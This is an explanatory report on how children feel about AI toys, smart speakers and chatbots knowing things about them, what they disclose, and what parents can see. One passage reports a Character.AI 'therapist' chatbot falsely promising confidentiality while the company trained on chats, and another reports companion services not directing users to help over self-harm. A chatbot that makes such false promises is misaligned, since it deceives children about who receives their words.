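The youngest children might prefer a robot without memory because simple questions and answers are familiar to them, and because a robot that keeps asking questions lets them do more of the talking. They may also have missed the signs of memory, since "you're back!" is easy to take for an ordinary greeting.

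### Does it matter how the machine found out?

The Jimmy and PIPER results may differ because children accept a machine knowing what they have told it, but dislike it knowing things it found out in a way they can't see. Jimmy used a hidden antenna, while the PIPER that remembered used what the child had told it minutes earlier.

In *Laughing is Scary, but Farting is Cute*, Yip, Sobel and colleagues (2019) studied what children find creepy about technology. They held four design sessions with 11 children aged 7 to 11 and interviewed eight of them. In one session, the researchers described a robot vacuum cleaner that called out the children's names in a parent's voice. A girl with the pseudonym Akane objected to the disguised voice, rather than to the machine knowing her name, because it was unclear who was speaking. She thought that if her parents had really recorded the message, they would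 have said it was a recording.

The same children had no problem with a water bottle that openly reported to their parents how much they drank. Two of them designed a rubbish bin that scanned faces, told the child that it had deleted the scan, and had a button for deleting data. Another boy was comfortable with the iPod recording his interview because someone could delete the recording. So control mattered to them as well as openness. Their worst fears, though, were about a machine hurting them or replacing their parents, and they feared losing privacy mainly because it could lead to those dangers. They imagined a device listening and stalking in order to become like them or their family.

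Appearance could outweigh all of this. The children overwhelmingly wanted Woobo, an internet-connected toy robot with a microphone, because it "looks so cute". One boy disagreed in principle, arguing that a cute machine doing creepy things is worse. These children had spent one to four years designing technology with researchers, so they were probably better than most at explaining what bothered them. The researchers also wrote several scenarios around features they already suspected were creepy.

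In the final conversation, children reacted most warmly to the proactive version of PIPER, even though it had received their game ratings over a network and not from them. They also had not told it which superhero they had picked for their story when it said it hoped that character was in it. Across the experiment, coders saw negative emotion at fewer than 5% of the moments they examined. These results count against the explanation that an unseen source is enough to make children uneasy.

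PIPER's wording may have made the difference, because it suggested that PIPER was observing or guessing. When it told a child "You look like you had fun", the child could assume that it had read her face. "I bet it was storytelling!" sounds like a guess, and a guess among three activities is often right. Jimmy's knowledge was harder to explain. Five characters make ten possible pairs, so a guess had only a one-in-ten chance of being right, and Jimmy didn't present it as a guess. The child had also hidden the characters and was still holding the closed chest.

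A better version of the explanation is that children become uneasy when a machine knows something they thought it couldn't know. Their reaction would then depend on where they imagine the machine got the information, and they may be wrong about that, as they were with PIPER. They would also react this way to information that isn't private. In *Toys that listen, talk, and play*, Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) watched eight children aged 6 to 11 play with Curio's AI toys. One boy, who didn't expect a soft toy to know multiplication, remarked that "it's weird when a stuffie knows 12 times 12".

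Even this version explains little about how the youngest children reacted. They had told PIPER what they had been doing, so they could easily have understood how the remembering robot knew, but their positive reactions faded faster than with the forgetful robot. Leite and colleagues favour the explanation that children of any age are pleased when a robot brings up something it remembers that matters to them. They also conjecture, but did not test, that the guess would have worked better still if it had used opinions the children knew they had given PIPER.

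What a robot remembers could also make it more disturbing. *Not Forgotten* (2026), a study of a humanoid robot head called Kim, found that memory had no effect on how disturbing people found the robot in a video. It warned that this might change if a robot unexpectedly recalled sensitive details in a live conversation. Nothing that Jimmy or PIPER knew was sensitive, and none of these experiments tested a toy that brings up a brother's crying or a grandfather's death.

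To separate these explanations, researchers would need to keep the fact the same and vary only how the machine got it. A toy could mention a child's pet after the child told it about the pet, after the child watched a parent type in the pet's name, or with no apparent source. *Tailored to you* used part of this design for another purpose, comparing a chatbot that remembered details from earlier sessions with one that started with background information participants had submitted before the study.

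For children, the case most worth testing is the one where a parent gives the machine the details, because real toys already work this way. If a girl doesn't know that her father told her toy about her brother on the set-up form, she is in much the same position as the children who met Jimmy. Yip's study suggests that telling her would help, because the children in it generally trusted their parents' judgement about technology. This is an inference from a small group, but a family could easily act on it.

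### When children begin to object

Children seem to feel uneasy in the moment at a younger age than they start to think that someone has done wrong. In a 2018 study by the psychologist Susan Gelman and her colleagues, more than 300 children aged 4 to 10 and a group of adults judged a person who used a GPS device to track a backpack, a favourite object or a pet. According to the University of Michigan's *Young children unconcerned about digital tracking by strangers*, adults consistently disapproved when the person didn't own the item, and mentioned stealing, stalking and the lack of permission, but children aged 4 to 7 approved.

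Even at 4 or 5, however, children considered it less acceptable for someone to track another person's things than their own, and by 6 or 7 some could say why ("Because sometimes it's kind of private"). The younger children seemed not to understand how tracking could do harm. Children were even more negative about someone who put a device on an object and never tracked it than about someone who put it there to track the object. The researchers suggest they may have seen a tracker as a way to find lost things, which would explain this reaction.

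In *The Roles of Privacy and Trust in Children's Evaluations and Explanations* (2021), Gelman, Cuneo and colleagues extended the question to ages 5 to 17 and to people looking at someone else's digital photos. Roberts sums up the two studies in *How do kids understand digital privacy?*, reporting that children under 6 felt positive about tracking, each older group trusted it a little less, and feelings shifted markedly to negative at around 11 or 12.

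These studies asked about people with tracking devices, so applying them to a toy that knows a child's name requires some interpretation. They fit the experiments in one respect, because the younger children, who liked hearing their name and reacted little to Jimmy's revelation, would on this evidence also have had little reason to think that anyone had wronged them. The children who met Jimmy and PIPER were all 10 or younger, below the age at which disapproval becomes common. A nine-year-old could be uncomfortable with Jimmy without being able to say what was wrong with it. When Leite and Lehman asked afterwards, most of the children couldn't remember or describe the revelation.

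The youngest children's comfort is therefore weak evidence that they will still accept a practice when they are older. A girl who is glad at six that her toy remembers everything may object at twelve, and a company that keeps transcripts until someone deletes them could still have what she said. Teenagers may well react differently again, but the experiments with voice assistants and robots included no one aged 13 to 17.

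### Children with today's AI toys

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have asked children directly how they feel about an AI knowing their name. Recent research instead shows how children behave when they meet a language-model toy, and many of them test it.

In *If My Toy Could Talk* (Xiao, Rajapaksha and colleagues, 2026), 76 children aged 7 to 9 designed AI versions of their own toys at a summer school and then talked to them. The children sent 1,541 messages that tested the toys. About 87% tested the toy's identity, knowledge or abilities. The other 200 or so tested its memory or its relationship with the child, and some children told the toy something and later checked whether it remembered. These children apparently thought a toy should be able to show what it remembered. This fits the idea that children accept a machine's knowledge when they supplied it, but the researchers analysed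 worksheets and message logs, so they could not tell whether children were comfortable when the toy repeated what they had told it. Teachers also led the sessions and encouraged the children to test their toys, so children at home might do so less.

The children in Dangol and colleagues' study likewise treated the toys as new acquaintances. They asked about birthdays and favourite colours, and one girl was disappointed that a toy had no phone number, because she wanted it to be able to talk to them at any time. When the toy Grem asked for a name, a girl with the pseudonym Nina lifted it closer and told it hers without reluctance.

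Dangol and colleagues' toy, Grem, then used the name for the wrong child. When another girl, Ivy, asked whether it liked swimming, it called her Nina in its reply. The older experiments had no such mix-ups because a hidden operator could see who was speaking. This is only one exchange, but Ivy's answer showed surprise that Grem couldn't swim and gave no hint that the name bothered her.

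## What children understand about these systems and what they tell them

Most children who use smart speakers and chatbots can say that they are talking to a machine. A girl who tells a toy her name, for example, knows that it is a toy, but she probably doesn't know where her name goes next. Many children worry about who else might hear, but they tend to imagine a brother, a burglar or a stranger, and seldom the company that runs the machine. This helps to explain why children who care about their secrets still tell some of them to Alexa or ChatGPT.

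### How children think the machine works

For *Alexa doesn't have that many feelings*, Andries and Robertson (2023) surveyed 166 children aged 8 to 11 about smart speakers at two Scottish primary schools in 2022, and held small-group discussions with 28 children aged 6 to 11. They report that 92% of the children surveyed had a smart speaker at home, usually an Alexa. Both schools were in fairly prosperous areas. Only two interviewees were under 8, so the study offers little evidence about the youngest users.

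When asked to choose a label for Alexa, 82% of the children picked "artificial intelligence" and 1% picked "human". They were less sure what it could do. On whether it could think for itself, 29% thought it could and 39% answered "maybe". Separately, 35% believed it always gave correct information.

Children's explanations of how Alexa works varied widely. One nine-year-old thought that people at a computer listened for the word "Alexa" and then typed the answers. That is not how Alexa works, though people did control what the robots Jimmy and PIPER said. An eight-year-old proposed that a very clever man had plugged himself into one device and then into many more. Two ten-year-olds wondered whether programmers had stored an answer to every possible question, until one objected that the programmers would have needed to know the future to answer questions about the weather.

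One of the most accurate accounts came from a boy in his last year of primary school. He described microphones, a wake word and a huge collection of recorded voices that helps Alexa understand any accent. His account ended when the kitchen lights came on, and he didn't mention what happens to the recording afterwards. Most of what matters for privacy happens on the internet, and Andries and Robertson cite research suggesting that children may not fully grasp its complexity until 13 or later. They also cite a small study of smart toys, with nine pairs of parents and children aged 6 to 10, in which most did not realize the toys were recording them.

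Eight-year-olds trusted the speaker much more than older children did. Overall, 62% of the children trusted it less than a friend, 28% trusted it the same and 9% trusted it more. Among the 55 eight-year-olds, 49% trusted it as much as a friend and 13% trusted it more. Together, that is 62% of the eight-year-olds, compared with about a quarter of the 111 older children (roughly 27) who trusted it at least as much as a friend. These figures compare different children at one time, not the same children as they grew up, but the gap is too large to dismiss.

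Fewer children told Alexa secrets than their trust in it might suggest. Overall, 82% said they did not, though those aged 8 and 9 were more likely to tell it secrets than those aged 10 and 11.

### Which listeners worry them

The Scottish children cared a lot about who might be listening, and strangers bothered them about twice as often as family did.

| Question | Yes | Maybe | No |
|---|---|---|---|
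| Would you be upset if strangers could listen to everything you have said to Alexa? | 71% | 12% | 17% |
| Would you be upset if other people in your house could? | 34% | 22% | 44% |
| Would you feel comfortable if Alexa could recognize you by your voice? | 61% | 18% | 21% |

In the interviews, all the children objected to strangers listening. They worried that a stranger might learn a postcode or passcode and hack the family, or find out where they lived and break in. One eight-year-old said a murderer could be listening. Several children said they would break the speaker, throw it out of the window or give it away.

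Children also worried about being embarrassed in front of their families. One child didn't want a brother to know which songs and games the child had asked for, because he always made fun of them. Most interviewees disliked the idea of relatives having access, but only a third of the children who filled in the questionnaire said it would upset them. Hearing other children complain about their siblings may have prompted more of the interviewees to object.

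Some children also feared that the machine itself would pass on a secret. A ten-year-old boy imagined his secret travelling across Amazon's network to a friend's Alexa, which would repeat it when the friend asked for a secret. A younger group thought that Alexa and Siri might work together and make a secret go viral. Alexa doesn't pass secrets around like this. The boy was right that his words could leave the house, but they are more likely to reach a company than another child.

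The children mentioned companies much less often. Only one of the 28 interviewees mentioned third-party companies, although they provide many of Alexa's add-on services, some of which require personal data. A boy of about 11 joked that if he told Alexa he was sad, it would give him adverts for "anti-crying material", which is roughly how targeted advertising works. In the questionnaire, one child wrote that a switched-off Alexa listens and "tells the company that it works for". Andries and Robertson report no child who worried that a company might sell old conversations or train a model on them.

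The children's silence about what Amazon does with recordings is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the researchers asked about secrets, relatives and strangers but not about this. A child who had views on it had little reason to give them. The interviews also took place in 2022, when few adults talked about training language models on conversations.

Zwart (2021), in *Agents presenting themselves as Strangers during Privacy Permission Requests*, asked about the company more directly. At two Dutch primary schools, 79 children aged 8 to 12 talked for five minutes with a machine called Rob. For some children Rob was a Furhat, a robot head with a moving projected face, and for others it was a Google Home Mini, a small smart speaker. Either way, Rob said that a company called Robot B.V. had programmed it and asked permission to collect four pieces of information. Zwart then asked the children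 to say who had received their personal information.

Of the 60 children in the final analysis, 35% answered that only Rob had received their personal information, 28% chose both Rob and the company, and 10% chose the company alone. Fewer than four in ten counted the company as a recipient, although the machine had named it minutes earlier. The remaining 27% (16 children) said they had given out no personal information.

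That last answer is odd, because almost every child had agreed to tell Rob their name. Zwart scored each answer from 1 for a firm no to 4 for a firm yes, and the averages for the name were so close to 4 that at most four of the 60 children could have refused. So at least 12 of the 16 who said they had given nothing personal had already agreed to give their name. They may have forgotten, but it seems more likely that they did not consider a first name personal information. If so, a warning not to share "personal information" with a toy would not stop these children from telling it their names.

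### What they tell chatbots

eSafety's survey of Australians aged 10 to 17, which it ran in February and March 2026, shows how common disclosure to chatbots has become. Some 64% of those aged 10 to 12 had used an AI assistant, and so had 87% of teenagers. ChatGPT was far ahead, with 70% of all the children having tried it. Only 8% had ever used an AI companion. Among children who had used either kind of system, one in five did so at least daily.

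Schoolwork and finding things out were the most common uses, but 54% of these users had also used a chatbot for something personal or social. A third had asked what to do in a situation, and a third had asked about their physical health. Fewer had talked about feelings or challenges (22%) or asked for advice about mental health (20%). Overall, 37% had shared at least one kind of information that eSafety classed as personal, private or sensitive.

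| What they had shared | Share of users |
|---|---|
| Photos of themselves or friends | 20% |
| Their birthday | 12% |
| Things they had told nobody else, such as secrets | 12% |
| Where they study or work | 11% |
| Their full name | 11% |
| Full names of friends or family | 6% |
| Their address | 5% |

Children may have entered some of the names and birthdays in registration forms rather than conversations. When eSafety left out those details, the total fell only to 32%. The 11% who had named their school or workplace may have revealed more than they realized, since knowing a child's school quickly narrows down who the child is.

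About 3% of users said wanting to share a secret was a reason they used a chatbot, but 12% had told one something they had told nobody else. Most of these children were probably looking for something else, such as advice, when they shared the secret. Among those who had discussed personal things with ChatGPT, only 9% had done so from the first use, while 34% had done so after using it a few times and 35% after using it a lot. A warning on the sign-up screen would therefore reach most of these children well before they discussed anything personal.

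eSafety found that the overall rate of sharing was similar at all ages from 10 to 17, whereas in the Scottish study older children confided less in their speakers. The two results can't be compared directly, because eSafety left out Alexa and similar home assistants and asked whether children had ever shared something, not whether they usually did. But a chatbot that can discuss a problem at length gives a teenager more reason to confide than a speaker that mostly plays music.

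eSafety recruited the children through their parents, and warns that some may have under-reported what they did. It also asked what they had shared and not whether they worried about it, so the survey cannot show whether the children who confided most were also the least concerned.

### Why they tell a machine

This is partly because these systems talk somewhat like people. A ten-year-old in the Scottish study called Alexa a friend who plays whatever you ask for and never refuses. Some children in Zwart's study told Rob things it hadn't asked about, including being bullied at school and feeling insecure about a medical diagnosis.

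A face made almost no difference to how much children disclosed. On the four-point scale, children who talked to the robot averaged 2.36 and those who talked to the speaker averaged 2.38. Zwart had expected a face to matter too, because research had found that adults disclose more to a machine with a body. With 60 children, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. It also varied only the machine's appearance. Both versions of Rob had the same name, told the same joke and asked the same friendly questions about school, so a human-like way of talking may still encourage disclosure, even if a face adds little.

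Direct questions seem to matter more. Before the experiment, Zwart surveyed other children on how willing they would be to give each piece of information. The table compares their answers with what children did when Rob asked, combining all the groups in the experiment.

| Information | Survey of intentions | When Rob asked |
|---|---|---|
| Name | 2.27 | 3.83 |
| Phone number | 1.55 | 1.73 |
| Brand of computer at home | 1.30 | 2.00 |
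| Names of the two people closest to them | 1.12 | 1.90 |
| Average | 1.56 | 2.37 |

The score for the name rose from near "hesitant no" in the survey to almost a firm yes in the experiment. Rob gave an innocent reason for asking, that he wanted to address the child personally, and it is awkward to refuse your name to someone who has just introduced himself. But different children took part in the survey and the experiment, so the comparison cannot prove that the question itself made the difference.

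The score for phone numbers was low partly because some children didn't know one by heart. Several told Zwart they would have given a number if they had. Some didn't know the brand of their computer either. These children counted as refusing, so willingness to disclose was higher than the table shows.

Children also confide in machines because they expect the machines not to gossip. An eight-year-old in Scotland said, "Friends have mouths – Alexa does not", and two of the interviewees trusted their smart speakers more than their friends for this reason. A ten-year-old boy said that on a really bad day he would talk to Alexa because he needed to talk to someone and didn't want it to be a human.

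Henkel, Baugus and colleagues (2019) found the same belief in a more serious setting in *User expectations of privacy in robot assisted therapy*. They analysed 142 interviews with children aged 8 to 17 in Mississippi about bullying at school. A humanoid robot conducted 75 and young adults conducted the other 67. To make the two kinds of interview as similar as possible, hidden researchers chose every line for both, and the human interviewers read theirs from a screen behind the child. Afterwards, another researcher asked the children what they thought of the interviewer.

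Of the children who had talked to a robot, 19% said that it would protect their privacy and that they could tell it sensitive things without worry. Only 7% said this about a human interviewer. Feeling free from judgement was also more common with a robot (11%) than with a human (3%). Several children reasoned that a robot wouldn't pass on what they said because it had nothing to gain.

The percentages are low partly because the researchers did not ask about privacy. They counted children who brought it up while explaining other answers, and many more may have held the same belief without mentioning it. Children in the robot group also answered two extra questions, which gave them more chances to mention privacy, but the combined difference for privacy and judgement remained statistically significant without those answers.

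The result is striking because a researcher had told every child and parent beforehand that the session would be recorded. Cameras and microphones were running, and two people were following the conversation from another room. The children were right that the robot had no friends to tell, but this had no bearing on who would have the recording. One child did see the problem, saying that talking had felt good but that they had held back because "I don't know where it was going to".

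Unexpectedly, the difference between robot and human interviewers was larger among older children. Among those aged 12 to 17, 44% of the children with a robot interviewer mentioned privacy or freedom from judgement, compared with 15% of those with a human. Among those aged 8 to 12, the figures were 18% and 9%. Teenagers may explain themselves better, but with a human interviewer they mentioned these things only slightly more often than younger children did. They may have more to hide from people, and so more reason to value talking to a robot. Henkel and colleagues did not report how much bullying the children revealed to each kind of interviewer, so the study shows which kind they thought they could trust but not whether they told it more.

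Many children are reluctant to confide in a chatbot. In Vahedian Movahed and Martin (2025), *Ask Me Anything*, pupils at a US school tried a chatbot that answered questions about dinosaurs, shoes and astronomy. The researchers then asked whether they would tell it a secret or ask it for advice if it could answer anything. Roughly half of the 31 who took the survey said yes. One boy of 12 or 13 said no because it was an AI and he didn't trust it. The question combined secrets with advice, though, so some who said yes may have been willing only to ask for advice.

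The older Scottish boys also objected that confiding in Alexa would be pointless, because it would say "Okay" or that it didn't know that one, whereas their parents would probably do something. This was a good reason not to confide in a 2022 smart speaker, but it is a weaker reason not to confide in a current chatbot, which can give a sympathetic and detailed reply.

### Promises a chatbot cannot keep

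When a smart speaker says "Okay," the child has to decide whether it can keep a secret, but a chatbot can claim that it will. The Character.AI "therapist" that promised its testers confidentiality called the user's privacy its "top priority" and ended with "That's a promise," according to Jones, who quotes it from a court filing by the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia.

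The promise was false from the start, before the bankruptcy sale. Character.AI states in its own documentation that it trains its models on users' interactions, which may contain personal information. Kentucky's attorney general alleges that the company used minors' emotional disclosures to improve its model and concealed this, which a court would still have to test.

No one at the company needed to write the false promise of confidentiality. A language model playing a therapist produces the kind of thing therapists say, and therapists often promise confidentiality. A human therapist who makes that promise is bound by professional rules and controls the notes, but the chatbot's promise had no comparable safeguards.

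This kind of false confidentiality is particularly risky for children because it confirms what many of them already believe. A child who thinks Alexa has no mouth is partly right, but a promise of secrecy discourages her from working out the rest. The testers from the US PIRG Education Fund and the Consumer Federation of America showed that a chatbot can make such a promise, but not how often children receive one or act on it.

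### When a private question helps

Children sometimes have good reason to tell these systems private things. In eSafety's survey, 12% of users had turned to a chatbot to ask about something private or embarrassing, and 10% to talk without being judged. A twelve-year-old who is too embarrassed to ask an adult about a change in her body may otherwise get no answer, or a worse one from a classmate.

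The benefit may be greatest for children who have few people to ask. Among teenage users who were gay, bisexual or otherwise sexually diverse, 37% had talked to a chatbot about feelings or challenges, compared with 21% of their straight peers. They were also much more likely to have told one a secret (29% against 10%) or their sexuality (26% against 5%). Only 86 of these teenagers answered, so the figures are approximate, but the differences are large. eSafety suggests they may be looking for connection they lack offline. Exposure could also do these teenagers the most damage, especially if their families don't know about their sexuality.

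Whether confiding helps also depends on the reply. Most users in the survey (62%) had felt reassured or proved right by a chatbot, which isn't the same as getting good advice. About 6% said they had received harmful advice from one. When eSafety used its legal powers to question four popular companion services, it found that three did not direct users to help when they detected self-harm in a conversation. A child who confides in a chatbot privately may then be in danger without anyone knowing.

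Talking to a chatbot doesn't necessarily replace talking to people. Among children who had felt bad because of a chatbot, 63% had told a real person about it at least some of the time, and 46% had told the chatbot. The survey can't show whether children who confided in chatbots would otherwise have confided in someone else.

A child who asks an embarrassing question benefits from the answer and from nobody she knows hearing her ask. Neither benefit requires the company to keep the question for years, so the value of a private place to ask is a weak argument for storing what children say there.

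### Do concern and disclosure conflict?

Children seem to show what researchers call the privacy paradox, in which people say they value privacy and then give their information away. Most of the Scottish children would be upset if strangers could hear them, yet they had Alexa at home. Zwart's children gave their names far more readily than the survey answers suggested.

Zwart also found no link between privacy awareness and disclosure in the same children. The correlation was −0.04, where 0 means no relationship and −1 would mean that the more aware children always disclosed less. With 60 children, the true figure could plausibly lie between about −0.3 and 0.2, so a modest link remains possible. "Awareness" meant remembering what Rob had said it would do with the information. A child could remember that Rob would use her name to address her personally, and see that as a good reason to give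 it.

That suggests that when children say they care about privacy, they mostly mean privacy from other people, such as a brother who might laugh or a burglar who might find the house. When they decide whether to tell a machine something, they consider whether it will tell those people. If they believe it won't, confiding in it is consistent with their concern rather than paradoxical, and may even be a way of acting on it. The boy who talks to Alexa on a bad day is protecting his privacy from everyone he knows, though he may misjudge the company that receives what he says.

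Misunderstanding the audience probably accounts for much of the apparent conflict among younger children, since so few of Zwart's children realized that the company had received anything. But the gap between what Zwart's children said they would do and what others did when Rob asked suggests that a polite request can also overcome a child's caution, as it can an adult's. And some teenagers surely know that a company keeps their chats and decide that the help is worth it.

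If so, making the company visible should lead children to disclose less. Zwart tested a version of this. For about half of the children, the machine changed its voice whenever it asked for information, and the robot also changed its face, so that a stranger representing Robot B.V. seemed to be asking. Disclosure fell slightly, from 2.50 to 2.18 with the robot and from 2.40 to 2.29 with the speaker, but chance could easily have produced differences of this size.

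The test was weak, though. Zwart told the children what the stranger represented only after the conversation, so they were reacting to an unfamiliar voice rather than to a company. Many didn't think the voice was a stranger's. With the speaker, only 6 of 20 children did, and Zwart left the rest out of the analysis. As a better experiment, Zwart proposes telling some children beforehand whom the stranger represents.

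Most of the Scottish interviewees said they would use their speaker less, or only for impersonal things, if relatives or strangers could see what they had said to it. They did not realize that others in the household might already be able to look up that history.

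## What parents worry about and how much of a child's conversation they should see

A child's parents usually own the account for a speaker or toy, and they are the people most likely to look up what the child has told it. Parents worry about what companies do with recordings, but they seem to worry more about what a chatbot might do to their child. Many would like to read the conversations to find out, but they can only read what the company has kept.

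### What parents fear most

Parents' worry about recording comes up most clearly with toys for very young children. For a project called AI in the Early Years, researchers filmed 14 children at London children's centres playing with Gabbo, a soft toy from Curio, and then interviewed each child and a parent. According to the University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children*, a March 2026 summary of the project's first findings, many parents worried about what the toy might be recording and where the information would go. When the researchers were choosing a toy for the study, they found that many makers' privacy practices were unclear or lacked important details. Parents shopping for a toy are unlikely to find out more. Nurseries may not be much help either, since nearly half of the early-years staff surveyed didn't know where to find reliable information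 on AI safety for young children.

These families worried about recording, but parents and educators also feared that children would grow attached to a toy that, as one practitioner put it, "they think loves them back, but doesn't". The summary gives no count for either fear, so it is unclear which was more common. Some parents were still keen on the toys, including one who said, "If it's sold, I want to buy it."

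Privacy seems to rank lower among parents' worries when older children use chatbots. *Me, Myself and AI research*, from the British online-safety charity Internet Matters, drew on surveys of parents and of children aged 9 to 17. Parents' top concerns included over-reliance on chatbots, too much time spent on them, and wrong information. Privacy isn't among the concerns listed, although children wanted schools to cover it in lessons on AI. The list may be incomplete, so privacy could have come just below these three.

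The difference probably depends partly on what parents can see. A microphone in a teddy bear is a fairly obvious reminder that somebody might be listening. A parent whose son does his homework with ChatGPT can see that the essay isn't his own work, but not what OpenAI stores. Age may matter too, because over-reliance on a chatbot for revision isn't a risk for a four-year-old. On this evidence, privacy is a common worry among parents but often not the main one.

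Many parents in the Internet Matters research had not told their children about their concerns, and some parents don't know there is anything to discuss. *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots* (Driscoll, Vucharatavintara and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 Common Sense Media survey in which 64% of parents did not know their teenager had used generative AI.

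### Where parents and children disagree

The evidence is mixed on whether parents worry more than their children do. Van Brummelen, Kelleher and colleagues (2022), in *What Do Children and Parents Want and Perceive in Conversational Agents?*, studied 49 children and parents from eight countries, including Indonesia, Iran, Japan and the United States. The children were 11 to 17. Families learned to program Alexa in two three-hour online classes and answered surveys before, during and after.

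Children found Alexa warmer and more human-like than their parents did, but they also raised relatively more concerns when both groups wrote down ideas for an ideal assistant. One participant thought an assistant should be able to look things up online but not take actions such as creating an account. The study doesn't show that children care more about privacy than their parents do, because the researchers counted information security together with other concerns, such as whether the assistant could get help in an emergency or might be frightening. The families also volunteered for six hours of programming, so they are unlikely to be typical.

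*Our business, not the robot's* (Levinson, McKinney and colleagues, 2024) reports on workshops at a museum in Indiana where parents and children discussed what a robot should be allowed to remember and share. The analysis covers six families with children aged 7 and over. Parents and children first separately filled in a booklet of yes-or-no questions about Haru, a tabletop robot made by Honda's research institute. The questions included whether it was okay for Haru to remember a girl's favourite cookie or to tell a boy's teacher which sums he got wrong. Each family then went through the booklet again together and had to agree on the answers.

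Children said yes much more often than their parents. Before talking, parent and child agreed on only about half of the questions. Whose answer prevailed after they talked depended heavily on the room.

| Setting | Agreed before talking | Joint answer matched the parent's | Joint answer matched the child's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 54% | 30% | 60% |
| Homework in the dining room | 50% | 38% | 44% |
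| Child's bedroom | 57% | 64% | 20% |

The last two columns apparently cover only the questions where parent and child had disagreed, and the remainder are presumably the families who settled on "maybe". With only six families, one child who refused to compromise could change these figures a lot.

The conversations are more informative than the percentages. Parents tended to defer to the child when the information seemed to be the child's own, as with homework, but were much less willing to when it might be shared outside the home. Several disliked the question of whether Haru could tell "someone" about the favourite cookie, because it didn't specify who. One girl decided that if the girl in the story wanted somebody to know, she would tell them herself. Every family refused to let Haru tell a toy company that a child wanted a big purple car, the only question to which nobody answered even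 "maybe".

Another girl was happy for the robot to store pictures of her face "if it's my personal one". Her mother had wanted to say no, but agreed after checking that the girl meant the pictures wouldn't go anywhere else. That condition was sensible, but it would be hard to verify with a real robot.

The parents did not always want to know more. One question was whether Haru could tell a girl's parents, if they asked, that she had eaten an extra cookie. A daughter said yes, but her mother said no: "A robot doesn't need to tattle on you." The mother wanted to hear the truth from her daughter and wasn't sure the robot's version would be right. A second mother also rejected tattling and called the cookie the child's own business. The cookie is a minor secret, and either mother might answer differently if the robot had heard that her daughter was hurting herself.

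Teenagers have bigger secrets, and some want to keep them from their parents. In *Understanding Adolescents' Perceptions of Benefits and Risks in Health AI Technologies* (2025), adolescents discussed ScribeBot, an imagined AI tool for medical appointments. One worried that it would record something the patient wanted to keep private and that the doctor would then tell a parent. The researchers took this to mean that some adolescents might be less honest with a doctor if such a tool were present.

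### What the tools let parents see

Parents can already choose from many tools, which differ in what they show the parent and what they require the company to do.

| Tool | What the parent learns | What the company has to do |
|---|---|---|
| On/off switch or time limit | Nothing about the conversation | Nothing further with the conversation |
| Full transcript | Every word, including what siblings said | Keep every word until the parent has read it |
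| Topic summary | Roughly what the child talked about | Run software over everything, after which it could delete the words |
| Alert | That something serious may have happened | Run software over everything, and perhaps have staff read the flagged part |

The simplest controls let parents allow or block a chatbot. Driscoll and colleagues mention Google's Family Link, which lets a parent turn Gemini on or off, and Apple's Screen Time, which can block ChatGPT on an iPhone. By contrast, Bondu lets parents read full transcripts of conversations with its toy. Full transcripts leave the least room for misunderstanding, but they also do the most damage if exposed, and outsiders did get access to conversations through Bondu's parent dashboard.

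A topic summary can needlessly alarm parents or falsely reassure them, even though it seems like a fair compromise. "Asked about knives" could describe a child who was cutting up carrots, and "talked about school" could cover a good mark or months of bullying.

ChatGPT relies on alerts and does not let parents read a teenager's chats. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* lists what a linked parent can manage, including quiet hours, voice mode, image generation, saved memories and whether OpenAI may use the conversations to improve its models. The memory and training settings limit what the company does with a teenager's words without showing those words to the parent. These settings are more useful than a transcript would be to a parent who worries mainly about OpenAI and not the teenager.

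Linking accounts requires the teenager's permission, Common Sense Media noted in an earlier review of the controls. Once the accounts are linked, the parent receives distress alerts by default, the European online-safety platform Better Internet for Kids (2026) reports in its summary of an OpenAI presentation.

An alert begins when software detects possible signs of danger. Jackson (2025), in *ChatGPT's New Parental Controls Include Notifications About Self-Harm*, reported that the system then sends the exchange to specially trained staff, who decide whether to contact the parent. The parent receives a warning but not the conversation, so strangers at the company may read messages that the parent can't see. Some teenagers would prefer this, but they should at least know about it before they start typing.

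### What parents ask for at different ages

Driscoll and colleagues interviewed 24 American parents of children aged 6 to 18 about what they would want to see of a child's conversations with a chatbot. They showed the parents up to 12 invented exchanges, including one in which a child asked how to start a small fire in a bedroom without getting caught and another in which the child just wrote "I love you."

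The most popular form of access was alerts about flagged activity, which 20 of the 24 parents wanted. Thirteen wanted to read full transcripts afterwards, eight wanted summaries, and only one wanted to sit beside the child throughout. Parents could ask for more than one, and these totals mean that at least nine wanted both alerts and transcripts.

Parents of younger children were more likely to want full transcripts, while parents of older children tended to prefer alerts. The study included too few parents to show at what age they should stop reading transcripts. Only four had a child aged 6 to 8, and the other age groups had six to eight parents each. Parents also considered the child's personality. What the child asked in a particular exchange had less effect on the kind of access they wanted, which suggests that parents decide how closely to watch a child and then stick to it.

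Few of the parents brought up the child's privacy. Some of those who did imagined monitoring conversations less as the child grew, so that an older teenager could ask for help with something sensitive without fearing that a parent would read it. Others thought constant access might feel intrusive but judged it necessary.

The interviews probably made parents keener on monitoring than usual. The researchers had selected exchanges that worried some parents in an earlier round, and each parent looked at a series of them within 45 minutes. The researchers acknowledge that this may have drawn attention to particular concerns. They also left schools, health conditions and family details out of the invented children's profiles, so the exchanges could not properly show a child giving away too much. We can therefore learn a good deal from the interviews about how parents weigh a child's safety against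 the child's privacy from them, but very little about how they would weigh either against the company's access.

Parents also have a much broader idea than OpenAI of what should trigger an alert. Twenty of the 24 worried that a child's question might show harmful intentions, such as wanting to hack an account or humiliate a classmate. One parent in the interviews asked for notifications about "trigger words" while looking at a question about forgetting to turn off the stove. ChatGPT's alerts cover self-harm and, since August 2026, disordered eating, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *What We Still Need to Know About the New ChatGPT for Teens*.

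An alert system that broad would go off constantly, and most of the alerts would be wrong. Suppose that one in 1,000 of a teenager's conversations is something a parent urgently needs to know about, that the software catches 90% of those, and that it wrongly flags 1% of the rest. These figures are invented, and the software is probably better than most. In 1,000 conversations it would produce on average

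1 × 0.90 = 0.9 correct alerts and 999 × 0.01 ≈ 10 false ones.

Only about one alert in 12 would be real. Each false alarm would take away some of the teenager's privacy and lead to an awkward evening, and after a few of them the parent might stop paying attention. Human reviewers can filter out false alarms, but this adds some delay and means another person reads the conversation. A company can also set a higher threshold for flagging conversations, but then it will miss more of the ones that matter.

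### Do the alerts arrive?

Two groups tested ChatGPT's alerts in the autumn of 2026, and both found that parents often heard nothing.

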